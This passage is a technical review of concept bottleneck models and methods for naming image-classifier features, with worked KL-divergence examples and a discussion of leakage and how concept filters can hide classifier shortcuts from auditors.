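*C* is the set of chosen concepts, **I**ᵢ is the CLIP vector of image *i*, and the rows of **R**(*C*) are the text vectors of the chosen concepts. The weights **β**ᵢ are the amounts of each text vector that are added together to approximate **I**ᵢ. The inner minimum finds the best weights for each image, and the outer minimum finds the set of concepts with the smallest total error.

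Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the algorithm is greedy, meaning that it adds one concept at a time and never reconsiders. It starts with the single concept that leaves the least error. (The printed algorithm has "arg max" at this step, which would choose the worst concept; the objective requires "arg min".) At each later step, it takes every remaining candidate's text vector and subtracts the part that the chosen vectors can already supply. Call the remainder **r**. Adding the candidate lowers the total error by

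Σᵢ (**I**ᵢ · **r**)² / ‖**r**‖²

The algorithm picks the candidate with the largest reduction. If **r** is zero, the candidate adds nothing new, so the algorithm discards it. The algorithm stops when it reaches the target number of concepts or runs out of candidates. Most of the computation depends only on the concepts already chosen, so the algorithm does it once per step and reuses it for every candidate.

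Gong and colleagues present the resulting concepts as independent, but they are only weakly so. Two different phrases almost never have exactly dependent vectors, so the rule about **r** seldom excludes a near-synonym. Dividing by ‖**r**‖² also means that only the remainder's direction counts, not its length. "Dark-tipped tail" could therefore join "black-tipped tail" in the list if the tiny difference between their vectors pointed towards something common in the images. The published explanations do contain overlapping concepts. For a frigatebird, the top three are a glossy black bird with long beaks, a white-bellied bird with black markings, and "black and vivid color combinations".

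Selection also separates each phrase from its prototype, because PCBM-ReD then stops using the SAE's activations. To score concepts for a new image, it rebuilds the image's CLIP vector from the chosen text vectors and uses the weights as concept scores. "Black-tipped tail" then names a direction in CLIP's text space, which may not match the feature whose images suggested the phrase. In the published examples, "an animal with a black-tipped tail" is a leading concept for both a cock and a Tibetan terrier.

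The method is supposed to rebuild each image's CLIP vector from only a few concepts. However, the appendix's search range for the number of non-zero weights starts at 650, and the vector has only 768 entries. An explanation shows the three concepts that contribute most, but with hundreds of others contributing, those three may account for only a small part of the decision.

### Proposing, testing and revising

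All the steps so far run once, in one direction, so a mistake in the summary stays in the list. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's response to correct the description, but it names individual neurons and doesn't use captions.

LINE starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, then generates five pictures of the concept, and the concept's score is the neuron's average activation on them. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one broader concept that covers the top three. LINE scores this as well and returns the highest-scoring concept.

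For one neuron, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell". Later rounds produced "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower, so "weightlifting" remained the chosen name. PCBM-ReD, by contrast, does not measure whether a summary fits the feature better or worse than the phrases it replaced. Across the neurons that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, the language model invented the winning concept in 25% of cases, and in the other cases the concept came from the starting vocabulary.

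LINE was compared with three other methods by measuring how often a generated picture of the concept activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. LINE scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Describe-and-Dissect, which captions crops and summarises the captions in a single pass, scored 0.76. But LINE searches for concepts whose generated pictures activate the neuron, which is also what this test measures, and LINE and the test use the same image generator. With a different generator, LINE's score fell but was still the highest of the four.

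A second test, which used no generated pictures, measured the correlation between a neuron's activation on real photographs and how well each photograph fits the description. LINE averaged 0.047 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.041. Both correlations are very low, and the gap depends on two networks for which the Describe-and-Dissect code had a bug. On the other four networks, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.058 and LINE 0.056. By this measure, LINE's ten rounds of revision did no better than Describe-and-Dissect's single pass of captioning and summarising.

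One likely reason is that LINE's score, like SLQ, cannot distinguish a concept from what usually accompanies it, such as the gym in a picture of weightlifting. Zaigrajew and colleagues also report that if a neuron responds to several unrelated things, the search may follow only one of them. In their tests, the search failed on a feature for graduation attire because none of the starting names was related to it. They add that the image generator must be able to draw the concept, so the method may not work for medical and satellite images.

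### Fixed vocabularies and trained decoders

Free captions can be wordy and can mention things that no image shows. LaBo, an earlier method that has a language model describe each class from its name, produced "very important bear" as a concept for the polar bear. In *V2C-CBM*, He, Zhu and colleagues avoid these problems by not using a language model to write concepts. They use a vocabulary of common English adjectives and nouns, pairs such as "red apple", and longer combinations such as "made of white fur", and remove any entry that contains a class name.

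One method chooses concepts for a class by collecting unlabelled photographs whose CLIP vectors are close to the class name. Each photograph, along with its cropped and rotated copies, votes for the five vocabulary entries closest to it, and the method keeps the entries with the most votes. Words for things that can't be seen rarely get votes, so they are filtered out without a separate judgement about which concepts are sensible. For the polar bear, the top three entries are "white bear", "white enclosure" and "white animal". "White enclosure" describes the surroundings, and a scorer given PCBM-ReD's instructions would probably have rejected it.

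When He and colleagues deleted all food words from the vocabulary and trained on photographs of food, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 29.7% with one training image per class, but only from 92.8% to 86.3% with the full training set. A model can classify most dishes correctly using concepts unrelated to food, so high accuracy is poor evidence that the words are right.

In *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, Liu, Zhang and Gu use phrases from GPT-3.5 for half of their concepts. The other half are vectors in CLIP's space that the classifier learns during training. To turn these vectors into text afterwards, they use a version of GPT-2 that they trained to recover a text from its CLIP vector.

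When the vectors were trained only to improve classification, GPT-4o found a connection between the decoded text and the image in about 0.05% of cases. Adding three training goals raised the share to 46.2%, close to the 48.5% for the GPT-3.5 phrases, while accuracy barely changed, from 84.60% to 84.54%. The first goal pulls each vector towards the images of its class and, up to a limit, towards the class name. The second keeps the vectors different from one another, and the third makes them resemble the vectors of ordinary concept phrases. The test was lenient, since GPT-4o had to accept a concept with "any relationship" to the image.

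The decoder produces text for any vector, including one that corresponds to no phrase, so an auditor who reads only the text cannot tell when a vector is meaningless. The extra training goals make the vectors easier to put into words by changing what the classifier uses. That is acceptable when building a new model, but it does not help to describe an existing one.

### What the filter hides from an auditor

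PCBM-ReD's instruction to avoid shortcuts makes sense for someone building a classifier, because a bird classifier that relies on beaks and feathers should still work when a gull is photographed in a car park. Someone auditing an existing classifier needs to find the shortcuts it uses. If it recognises leatherback turtles by the sand in the picture, "sandy beach" is the most important phrase on the list, but PCBM-ReD tells the scorer to mark it down.

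The filter may not remove the shortcut from the new model. It deletes the phrase for the shore, but the image vectors still contain the background, and the algorithm selects the concepts that best reconstruct those vectors. Other phrases can make up for the missing one. Part of the score for "black-tipped tail" could then come from the sea behind the bird, which is a form of leakage. An auditor would see a list of sensible bird features while the classifier still used the water.

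Gong and colleagues tested the scoring step with 39 volunteers. Each volunteer saw ten photographs from five datasets, with the model's prediction and its top concepts, and rated three statements from 1 to 5:

- The explanations are visually identifiable features.
- They faithfully describe the image.
- There is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction.

The explanations came from PCBM-ReD, from PCBM-ReD without the scoring step, or from LaBo, and each volunteer saw two of the three. The full PCBM-ReD had the highest ratings overall, and the differences between methods were statistically significant. LaBo did better on food, however. Gong and colleagues suggest that the captioner struggled to describe a dish without naming it, especially when cooking had made the ingredients hard to recognise.

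The first two ratings are useful evidence that the concepts are visible and fit the photographs. Here, "faithfully describe the image" refers to the accuracy of the caption. None of the ratings measures faithfulness to the classifier, because the volunteers had no information about how it worked. For the third statement, they could only judge whether the concept seemed a good reason for the prediction. If the classifier had used the shore in the background to recognise a gull, volunteers would probably give the true explanation, "bird at the shore", a low rating and a false one, such as "black-tipped tail", a high rating.

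The scorer's instructions also resemble the statements in the survey, since both favour visible features relevant to the class. The study therefore shows that DeepSeek-V3 can select concepts that people find convincing, but not whether the rejected concepts mattered to the classifier. The volunteers saw only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, whereas shortcuts do most of their harm when they cause mistakes.

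An auditor could ask for the rejected phrases and their scores. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more thorough solution by choosing the features first and naming them last. The method starts with a trained classifier and an SAE with unnamed features. Each round finds the images on which a small concept bottleneck differs most from the classifier, and the parts of those images that the classifier uses but the bottleneck does not. It then adds the SAE feature that best accounts for the difference. For example, one round added a feature for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws.

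A shortcut that the classifier relies on can enter the list like any other feature, because no language model judges whether features are sensible. Stammer and colleagues call this a limitation, since their bottleneck copies the classifier's faults, but it is an advantage for an audit. The final sets average 145 features across six image datasets, which is few enough to test each name by generating and editing images and to have a person check the results. The method can still miss a shortcut that the SAE did not capture as a feature, and Stammer and colleagues have not yet verified the names that their automated procedure assigns.

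## How do concept bottlenecks use KL divergence to tie features to named concepts?

Captioning starts from a feature and ends with a name, whereas a concept bottleneck model (CBM) usually starts from the names and learns a score for each one. Several recent CBMs include a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in this training. Depending on the model, the divergence may compare regions of a photograph, values of a concept score or probabilities of classes. An auditor needs to know which of these is being compared before drawing any conclusion from a close match.

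### A worked example

The KL divergence measures how far a probability distribution Q is from another distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose that the target probabilities for three bird species are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that a model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085

The divergence is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. The total is never negative, even though single terms can be, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same.

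Swapping P and Q gives 0.092, so the order matters, and it matters much more when one distribution has a probability near zero. If the model gave 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, the divergence would be 0.380 with the target first but only 0.116 with the model first. The order determines which mistakes training penalizes most.

### Matching where a concept's score comes from

Many CBMs avoid human labelling by using CLIP to estimate which concepts a photograph contains. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that in these models the score for a concept such as "barred black feather" can come from unrelated parts of the photograph. The researchers give each named concept its own prototype and train the network to base the concept's score on the places where the prototype matches. Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, these have names before training begins. For birds,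 the researchers listed twelve parts, such as the beak and the tail, and had GPT-4o suggest colours, patterns and shapes for them, which gave concepts such as "black beak".

Jeon and colleagues crop the photograph into patches that correspond to the cells of the classifier's feature grid, then use CLIP to narrow down the concepts for each patch. They compute the cosine similarity between the patch's CLIP vector and the CLIP vector of every concept name, and keep the seven best matches.

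The method trains the prototypes through a side task, predicting the photograph's class. As in ProtoPNet, it compares each prototype with every cell, here by cosine similarity. In each cell, it converts the similarities of the seven shortlisted prototypes into weights that sum to 1 and takes a weighted average of those prototypes. It then averages the results over the whole photograph and predicts the class from that average. This training makes a prototype resemble the cells in which CLIP shortlisted its concept, if the resemblance helps to identify the class.

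The KL term then connects the prototypes to the concept scores. Let **V**ₖ list how much each cell contributes to the score of concept *k*. The classifier averages its cells and applies a linear layer, so these contributions add up to the score, apart from a constant. Let **M**ₖ list the similarity of each cell to the concept's prototype, with a large negative number wherever the prototype is not among the cell's top three. The softmax function turns each list into positive weights that sum to 1, and the loss is

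Σₖ D(softmax(**V**ₖ) ‖ softmax(**M**ₖ))

Suppose a photograph has only three cells, showing a tail, a wing and the sea. The prototype for "black-tipped tail" matches them with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the concept's score draws on them in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This loss puts the score's distribution first, so the divergence is 0.092. Training reduces it by shifting the score towards the tail. The order suits the purpose because the divergence rises sharply when the score draws on a cell where the prototype hardly matches, but only slightly when the score leaves out part of the matching region.

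The divergence depends on how the score is distributed across cells, not on how high it is. Adding the same amount to every cell's contribution would raise the score but leave the softmax weights unchanged. The rest of the loss contains only the two class predictions, so no term compares the score with a label for whether the concept is present. The score is therefore tied to its name mainly by location, and different concepts, such as "black-tipped tail" and "forked tail", can share a location.

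Jeon and colleagues compared their model with two others on photographs of 200 bird species. The label-free CBM learns its concept scores from CLIP, and VLG-CBM learns them from the boxes that an object detector draws around concepts. All figures are percentages:

| Measure | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Locality-aware CBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class accuracy | 73.2 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| Leading concepts that GPT-4o judged present | 44.7 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
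| Highlighted area includes the named part | 65.3 | 53.8 | 72.4 |
| Share of the part's box that is highlighted | 37.6 | 30.6 | 51.2 |
| Overlap between highlighted area and box | 28.3 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Concept score left after blacking out the part | 87.2 | 90.4 | 79.3 |

The new model highlights much more of the named part than the label-free CBM does, but the overlap, which also counts highlighting outside the box, hardly improves. Its highlighted areas are therefore probably larger, and so more likely to include the part. The evidence is better on photographs of cars, where the overlap rose from 18.2% to 30.4%.

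The blackout test is more direct because it changes the image. Removing the named part lowered the concept score by only about a fifth. This somewhat understates the effect, since a score of 0.5, not 0, means no evidence either way. Even so, much of the score seems to come from something other than the named part.

The method also depends on CLIP's ability to recognise small patches. With 32-pixel patches instead of 56-pixel ones, the share of the part's box that was highlighted fell from 51.2% to 44.1%, because CLIP often could not identify which part of the bird a patch showed. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits CLIP's biases.

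### Leakage and the Minimal CBM

A concept's score can come from the right place and still have leakage, meaning it carries information about the class that the concept's name does not cover.

Ordinary CBMs permit leakage because their training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the score from carrying other information. Suppose that a network gives "black-tipped tail" a score of 4 for gulls over the sea and 2 for gulls on land. The usual sigmoid function converts these scores to probabilities of 0.98 and 0.88, so the model correctly reports a black-tipped tail in both cases. But the class layer receives the original scores and can use the gap between 4 and 2 to tell sea from land. If some species appear mostly over the sea, the gap improves classification, and training will tend to widen it.

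Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects in a room, to demonstrate the problem. They trained a CBM to predict an object's shape using only its colour and size as concepts. Colour and size are poor predictors of shape, and two variants that reduce each concept score to a yes or no before predicting the shape were right 29.7% of the time. The ordinary CBM was right 100% of the time, so its colour and size scores must also have contained information about shape.

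Their Minimal CBM penalises whatever a concept score contains beyond the concept's label. It adds random noise to each score, so that the score for image *x* follows a normal distribution with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ². A second normal distribution depends only on the label, with a mean *m* of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two, with the image's distribution first. When the variances are equal, it simplifies to

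D = (μ(*x*) − *m*)² / (2σ²)

Almudévar and colleagues set σ to 1, so the gulls with scores of 4 and 2 each have a penalty of (±1)²/2 = 0.5 nats. Moving both scores to 3 removes the penalty and closes the gap that revealed the background. A gull with a black-tipped tail and a score of −3 would have a penalty of 6²/2 = 18 nats. In effect, the KL term is a squared error that pulls every score towards one of two fixed values.

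The noise is necessary too. If training narrowed the scores to 3.1 and 2.9, the penalty would be only 0.005 nats per score, and without noise the class layer could still use the difference. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.2 is of little use to the layer.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues chose facts about the images that were not on the concept list, such as the colours of the floor and walls in Shapes3D. They then calculated how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those facts, beyond what the concept labels already revealed. For the bird photographs, they used 12 groups of attributes as concepts and the other 15 as the unlisted facts. The table gives the results in percent for three strengths of penalty:

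| Model | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | Bird leakage | Bird accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CBM | 18.1 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 2.5 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal CBM, medium penalty | 0.2 | 32.2 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0 | 30.1 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

With the weak penalty, measured leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5%, yet the model still identified every shape. The scores probably encoded the shape itself, which the measure detects only to the extent that knowing the shape narrows down the floor and wall colours. A low leakage figure is therefore weak evidence that the hidden information is gone, and the collapse in accuracy under the stronger penalties is better evidence. Almudévar and colleagues similarly argue that lower accuracy is not a defect here, because the listed concepts are insufficient for the task.

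The effect was much smaller on real photographs. On the bird photographs, the strong penalty reduced leakage by about a third, which is not much more than the variation between training runs, and lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely on varied images.

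Leakage also affects what happens when a user corrects a score. In an ordinary CBM, the correction replaces the score with a typical high or low value, which also changes any other information the score carried. In these experiments, correcting many concepts sometimes increased an ordinary CBM's errors. Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty improved the most after corrections, except on a set of animal photographs where all the models leaked little and performed almost equally.

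### Limiting what the concept layer keeps about the image

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise all the information about the image that the concept layer keeps, including information that the names do cover. They measure it as the mutual information between the images X and the concepts C, which is an average of KL divergences:

I(X; C) = average over images *x* of D(p(C | *x*) ‖ p(C))

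Here p(C | *x*) is the distribution of the concepts for one image, and p(C) is their distribution over all images. Suppose a model gives "black-tipped tail" a probability of 0.9 for half the photographs and 0.1 for the other half. The average probability is 0.5, and each photograph's divergence from it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats. If the model gave 0.5 for every photograph, the penalty would be zero, but the concept would not help distinguish one photograph from another.

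Two other terms prevent that outcome. Training aims to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

Z stands for the network's internal features, Y for the class, and β for the strength of the penalty. The first term uses concept labels to tie the concepts to the features, and the second preserves information about the class.

Because of the second term, this objective protects against leakage, as defined above, less well than the Minimal CBM does. The penalty discourages a concept score from carrying information about the image, such as the sea behind a gull. But if the sea helps to identify the species, it is also information about the class, and the second term encourages the score to carry it. The objective is better suited to removing details that do not help with classification.

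Galliamov and colleagues train one version with a direct estimate of I(X; C), the mutual information between images and concepts. The estimate compares an image's concept scores with those of a random batch. The other version uses a bound that contains a KL divergence between the true and predicted concepts, multiplied by 1 − β. If the labels are fixed, this KL term is an ordinary concept loss with less weight. The bound also includes an entropy term that favours noisier concept scores.

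Both versions improved the standard CBM in which the concept and class layers are trained together. On the bird photographs, class accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% with the bound and 72.6% with the direct estimate, while concept accuracy stayed at about 96%. On aPY, a more varied set of photographs, class accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.0% with the bound and 86.0% with the direct estimate. Results changed little on animal photographs.

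The Oracle Impurity Score measures leakage, which is how much a concept's score reveals about the other concepts beyond the correlations already in their labels. It fell from 4.69 to about 2.0 on the bird data. Since the background is not one of the concepts, the measure would not detect a concept score that also encoded the sea in the background.

The impurity score fell substantially only where leakage would be expected. For a CBM that passes on yes-or-no concepts, it fell from 4.31 to 2.56 when the two layers trained together, but only from 3.77 to 3.69 when they trained separately. With separate training, the class loss cannot push extra information into the concept scores.

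It is less clear that the penalty works for the stated reason. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 changed class accuracy on the birds by less than one percentage point, and Galliamov and colleagues call their results on the best value of β inconclusive. In some cases the ordinary CBMs kept less information about the image than the penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that ordinary CBMs also discard useful information. If so, the improvement cannot come simply from keeping less information.

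Adding the penalty also introduces random noise into the concept scores, which could itself reduce leakage. The noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the penalty also improved a model that already predicts a distribution for each concept, lowering its impurity score from 4.30 to 2.43.

### Matching a classifier's output to text

The three designs above all train a new classifier. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) describes how to convert an existing classifier into a concept bottleneck model, called U-F²-CBM, without changing the classifier's weights. This is closer to an auditor's situation.

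The existing classifier turns a photograph into a feature vector and then into probabilities **o** for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A separate sentence encoder, trained only on text, turns a phrase such as "an image of a goldfish" into a vector of 384 numbers. Sammani and colleagues train a small network to map the photograph's features into the same 384-dimensional space. The cosine similarity *s*ᵢ between the mapped photograph and the phrase for class *i* then serves as a new score for that class. The loss is

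L = −Σᵢ *o*ᵢ ln(softmax(**s**)ᵢ)

This is a cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence from **o** to the text-based distribution plus the entropy of **o**. For the three species in the first example, the cross-entropy is 0.887, the sum of the entropy (0.802) and the divergence (0.085). The existing classifier doesn't change, so the entropy is constant, and minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the divergence. If the two distributions matched perfectly, the divergence would be zero and the loss would be 0.802.

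The published formula and pseudocode would not allow a perfect match, however. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, and neither the formula nor the pseudocode scales them, so with 1,000 classes the softmax could not give any class a probability above about 0.7%. Unless the actual code rescales the similarities, the text-based version can learn the classifier's ranking of the classes but not its confidence.

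The concepts are added after this training, in a second step that requires no training. Sammani and colleagues take 20,000 common English words, remove class names and closely related words such as synonyms, and encode the rest with the sentence encoder. A word's score for a photograph is its similarity to the mapped photograph. Its weight for a class is its similarity to the class phrase. For example, "fins" counts towards "goldfish" because the encoder places the two close together.

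No concept word appears in the loss, so the KL divergence doesn't measure whether a photograph contains what a word describes. The word scores may also add no information beyond the class similarities. The 1,000 class phrases probably span all 384 dimensions of the text space. If so, a photograph's class similarities determine its position in that space, and therefore its score for every word. Two photographs with the same class similarities would then get the same score for "beach", even if only one showed a beach.

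For one photograph of a dumbbell, the top concept in the explanation was "lift arm on the side". Sammani and colleagues interpret this as a known bias, since many training photographs of dumbbells include the arm lifting them. But the sentence encoder could connect dumbbells with lifting arms from text alone. The explanation would be the same for a classifier that ignored arms, so an auditor can't tell from it whether this classifier uses them.

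The method preserves accuracy well. Across 40 classifiers, replacing the original class scores with the text-based ones lowered ImageNet accuracy by an average of about 0.2 percentage points. Routing the decision through the concept words lowered it further, for example from 75.8% to 73.9% for a ResNet-50. The best converted model reached 86.4%, compared with 79.5% for the best CLIP-based CBM in the comparison. Much of that lead comes from stronger starting classifiers. When both used a ViT-B/16 network, Sammani and colleagues' model reached 79.3% and the best CLIP-based model reached 79.5%.

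### An earlier method for images with reports

In *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models*, Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) had already used a related divergence to connect images with text. Their method, XCB, trains on images that come with descriptions, such as chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. One CBM predicts the class from the image and another from the text. Both learn their own yes-or-no concepts, and training encourages them to find the same concepts in an image and its description. After training, only the image model is needed, and the words the text model associates with a concept serve as its name.

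XCB measures agreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each distribution with the midpoint M = (P + Q)/2 and averages the results:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

This symmetric measure is about 0.022 nats for the distributions in the first example. The order of the distributions makes no difference, so neither the image nor the text serves as the fixed standard. On simple pictures of coloured shapes, replacing the measure with a KL divergence lowered the classification F1 score by 0.31 when the divergence was taken in one direction and by 0.27 in the other.

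On the bird photographs, XCB had an F1 score of 0.75, against 0.78 for an ordinary CBM. Its concepts matched human-labelled attributes somewhat better, scoring 0.21 against 0.16 on how far each concept captured a single attribute. On the X-rays, this score was only 0.04 for XCB and 0.02 for the ordinary CBM, which means few of the concepts matched anything on the radiologists' list.

Alukaev and colleagues also tested a shortcut by printing the class number in the corner of every training image and removing it for the test. XCB scored 0.01 to 0.04 higher than a standard classifier. The text did not mention the printed number, so agreement with the text slightly reduced the image model's reliance on it.

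### Agreement with a wrong reference

All these divergences measure agreement with a reference, and their calculation doesn't use the names. In the first worked example, swapping the names of the first two species in both lists would leave the result at 0.085. If the model then learned to match the target exactly, the divergence would fall to zero, but both names would still be wrong.

A Minimal CBM's KL penalty uses the concept label as its reference, so it cannot detect labels that don't match the concept's name. Suppose the labellers marked "black-tipped tail" whenever a gull had dark wings. The network could learn to give every dark-winged gull a score of exactly 3 and every other gull a score of −3. The KL penalty would be zero, and a leakage test would not detect the error because the score would carry no information beyond its label. The penalty on I(X; C) would not help either, because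 its reference is the average over all images, which does not depend on the concept's name.

In the Locality-aware CBM, the corresponding mistake would start with CLIP. If CLIP matched "black-tipped tail" to patches of dark wingtip, the prototype would learn to match wingtips, and the KL term would move the concept's score to the wingtips.

In U-F²-CBM, for example, the words linked to the ImageNet class "drake", a male duck, include "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the sentence encoder associates the name more strongly with the musician. A perfect match between the two sets of class probabilities would not correct this, because both sets describe the same class and the error lies in the meaning given to its name. Sammani and colleagues reply that "duck" is also among the leading words, and that the wrong associations supply only about 0.01% of the class score. But 20,000 words share that score,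 so an average word would supply only 0.005%.

Consistent errors like this are more dangerous than random ones. When Alukaev and colleagues replaced 10% of the descriptions of their coloured shapes with random ones, the F1 score fell only from 0.96 to 0.94. They warn that descriptions that always omit an important concept could do real harm, since no other example would contradict them. Labels from a single vision-language model carry the same risk because the model may repeat a mistake on every similar image.

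## How do concepts taken from captions compare with KL-trained bottlenecks?

Caption methods find a feature in a trained network and then name it. Most KL-trained bottlenecks start from a list of names and train features to fit them. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, associates starting from names with tasks where experts already know which concepts matter, and starting from features with tasks where they don't. An auditor rarely knows in advance what a classifier relies on, so starting from its features suits an audit better, provided the names are right.

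No study seems to have compared the two families using the same classifier and photographs. De Santis and colleagues compare M-CBM with three bottlenecks that use no KL term. Jeon and colleagues compare the Locality-aware CBM with three bottlenecks whose concepts don't come from captions.

Accuracy figures from separate papers can't replace a direct comparison. On the same 200 bird species, *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) reports 31.4% accuracy for the label-free CBM, while *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2024) reports 77.7%. The tests used different underlying networks, and the one in *VLG-CBM* limited the model to an average of five concepts per class.

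### What each order secures

The network has learned any feature we extract from it after training, but the feature's name is a guess. If people choose the names before training, they can pick ones they understand, but the network may learn something else under each name. A KL term reduces that risk only to the extent that its reference distribution is accurate.

Jeon and colleagues tested how well their named prototypes fit the photographs. For each point that annotators had marked as a part of a bird or car, such as a bird's wing, the researchers checked whether any of the ten best-matching prototypes was named after that part. At least one was in 66.5% of cases for birds and 84.0% for cars. The test is lenient because it allows ten prototypes, but it also counts some accurate names, such as "solid orange feather", as failures because they don't name the marked part.

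This model uses CLIP as its reference. According to *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a high CLIP score is hard to link to a place in the image, particularly when the image only suggests the concept. For example, a gull floating on the sea could score highly for "webbed feet" while its feet are under water.

The order also determines whether an unexpected feature can appear. Jeon and colleagues' bird concepts describe only twelve body parts, not the background. If the sea in the background helps to identify a species, the bottleneck must either lose that information or encode it in a concept that names something else. Knab and colleagues describe this problem for incomplete concept lists in general.

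M-CBM, by contrast, produced some concepts about skin tone for ordinary moles. De Santis and colleagues suspect that the highlighting on the skin around the mole misled GPT-4.1. But the classifier might really use skin tone, which an auditor would want to know. Lists that a language model wrote in advance for the same images included "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show.

| | Concepts taken from captions | KL-trained bottlenecks |
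| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Features of a trained network | Usually a list of names |
| What training secures | M-CBM: scores that match GPT-4.1's labels. PCBM-ReD: phrases that together rebuild CLIP's image vectors | Agreement with a reference, such as a location or a concept label |
| Unexpected features | Can appear, unless a filter removes them | Usually have no name of their own |
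| Leakage | M-CBM limits it by using few concepts per decision | The Minimal CBM penalises it; the Locality-aware CBM does not |
| Accuracy on birds | M-CBM 73.7%, original classifier 76.7% | Locality-aware CBM 75.2%, label-free CBM 73.2%. Minimal CBM 73.5% to 78.3%, ordinary CBM 77.6% |
| Main cost | A captioner's fees | Human labels, or CLIP scores for every patch |
| Correcting a wrong name | Rename the concept, relabel about 1,000 images, retrain | Change the list or the labels, retrain |

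The accuracy figures come from different set-ups, so each model can be compared only with the baseline beside it.

Users can also correct a single score, but in PCBM-ReD this may hardly change the prediction. Gong and colleagues try to select independent phrases, partly so that such corrections work, but the selection can still include near-synonyms. If a user sets the score for "black-tipped tail" to zero, "dark-tipped tail" may still supply most of the same vector.

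### Why M-CBM trains on labels instead of trusting its names

For the bottleneck, De Santis and colleagues train a new score to fit each SAE feature's name. They don't use the features themselves because it is hard to check whether a name describes what a feature does.

For each concept, the method selects up to 500 images that strongly activate the corresponding feature and an equal number that don't activate it, spread across the classes. GPT-4.1 labels these images 25 at a time, marking the concept as present or absent in each. It sees them in a grid, alongside a second grid of the 25 images that activate the feature most. A new concept layer learns to predict these labels from the original classifier's features, and a final linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores.

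This can change what a name refers to. Suppose a feature responds to red feet, but GPT-4.1 names it "webbed feet". If GPT-4.1 then labels the images for webbed feet, the new layer learns to detect webbing. The name is now correct for the new model, but the list of concepts no longer shows that the original classifier relied on red. That may suit someone building a classifier, but it could mislead someone auditing the original one.

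The reference grid might prevent this by showing GPT-4.1 that the feet are all red. To test the grid's influence, De Santis and colleagues replaced five of its 25 images with images of a different concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the target concept as present in 23.2% of the test images that showed this other concept, compared with 19.8% of ordinary images without the target. The difference is not statistically significant, but the test included only 293 images of the other concept and could have missed an increase of several percentage points. GPT-4.1 seems to rely more on the concept's name than on the reference images, so the grid probably wouldn't correct a wrong name.

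GPT-4.1's labels for 293 bird attributes matched human labels only 69.5% of the time, or 74.0% when the model received one image at a time. Some of the disagreement comes from human error, since a single non-expert labelled each attribute and had to distinguish colours as similar as red and rufous.

### M-CBM's accuracy and costs

M-CBM limits how many concepts explain a decision. A concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by its weight for that class. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose absolute contributions add up to at least 95% of the total, averaged over images and classes.

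For the great grey shrike mentioned earlier, the five largest contributions were 4.64, 1.75, 1.60, 0.30 and 0.23, and the other 273 concepts added about zero. The first three make up 94% of the total and the first four 97%, so this decision needs four concepts.

With an NCC of 5, M-CBM classified 73.70% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 76.67% for the original classifier. On ImageNet it reached 72.18%, compared with 76.15%. The loss was larger for skin lesions, where balanced accuracy, which weights every diagnosis equally, fell from 75.37% to 70.14%. M-CBM still did better than the other bottlenecks tested at the same NCC. The closest on birds was a modified VLG-CBM, with 69.12%.

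Five concepts may explain one decision, but an auditor of the whole bird model would have to check nearly all of its 278 concepts, because 271 have non-zero weights.

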